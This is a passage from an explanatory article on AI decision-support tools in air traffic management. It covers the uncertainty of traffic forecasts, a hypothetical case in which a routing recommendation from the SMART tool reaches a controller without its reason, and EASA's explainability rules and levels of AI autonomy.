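But the prediction becomes much less exact. An aircraft flying at 450 knots that departs five minutes late will be 37.5 miles behind its expected position, more than seven times the minimum separation. Nobody can tell two hours ahead whether two particular aircraft will come within five miles of each other. A planner can only estimate how many aircraft will be in a sector. If the estimate is 18 and the sector can safely hold 15, for example, the planner can send three elsewhere.

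An accurate forecast leaves the controller with fewer conflicts to solve, but if the forecast is wrong, the controller has to solve them at short notice. Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He thought SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it. They might have, but a wrong forecast could also send flights towards a storm and leave controllers only minutes to move them.

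### How a plan can reach a controller without its reasons

Suppose SMART predicts that a sector will be full at three o'clock and recommends a longer route around it for one flight. The specialists, the Command Center, the local managers and the airline all agree. An hour later, a controller several sectors away, who doesn't know the reason for the route, sees the aircraft making a detour in clear weather. Controllers like to give shortcuts, so this one clears the flight to go straight ahead, and it becomes the sixteenth aircraft in the predicted full sector, which can hold 15.

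Both decisions were sensible given what each person knew. No published report on SMART used here describes such a case, but the way recommendations reach controllers makes one possible. SMART is separate from controllers' systems, which protects those systems from its faults but also prevents its reasons from appearing directly on controllers' screens. A controller would depend on a colleague to pass the reason on.

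A short note on the flight's label might be enough, such as "avoid next sector until 15:30". The controller could read it in a second or two, and the end time would show when the reason expired. Without an end time, controllers might keep flights on a detour long after the congestion had cleared.

### What European regulators ask for

EASA's definition of explainability calls for understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and with "appropriate timing". The definition does not set a limit in seconds, and no single limit would be sensible, because an explanation that takes a minute to read would suit SMART's planners but would often be useless to a controller with Mallard's advice on the screen.

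EASA also sorts AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, in which the software can carry out its own decisions, either on tasks a person assigns or as a partner working towards a shared goal. Level 3 is more advanced automation. Requirements for explanations increase with the level. The Bluebird case study places its hypothetical advisor on the boundary between Levels 1 and 2, even though the controller approves everything. SMART is outside EASA's jurisdiction but would resemble Level 1, since people review each recommendation.

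In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which aimed to align aviation with the European Union's AI Act. It contained general specifications for trustworthy AI and left their application to particular fields, such as air traffic management, to a later proposal. Such a proposal is not binding until the authorities adopt it. Britain has left EASA, and the Bluebird case study finds no established route in Britain for approving an advisor that learned by trial and error.

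Rules that require explanations must also specify who should receive them. EASA's approach centres on a system's users. SMART's users are traffic managers, who could get a full explanation in good time while the controller handling the flight gets none.
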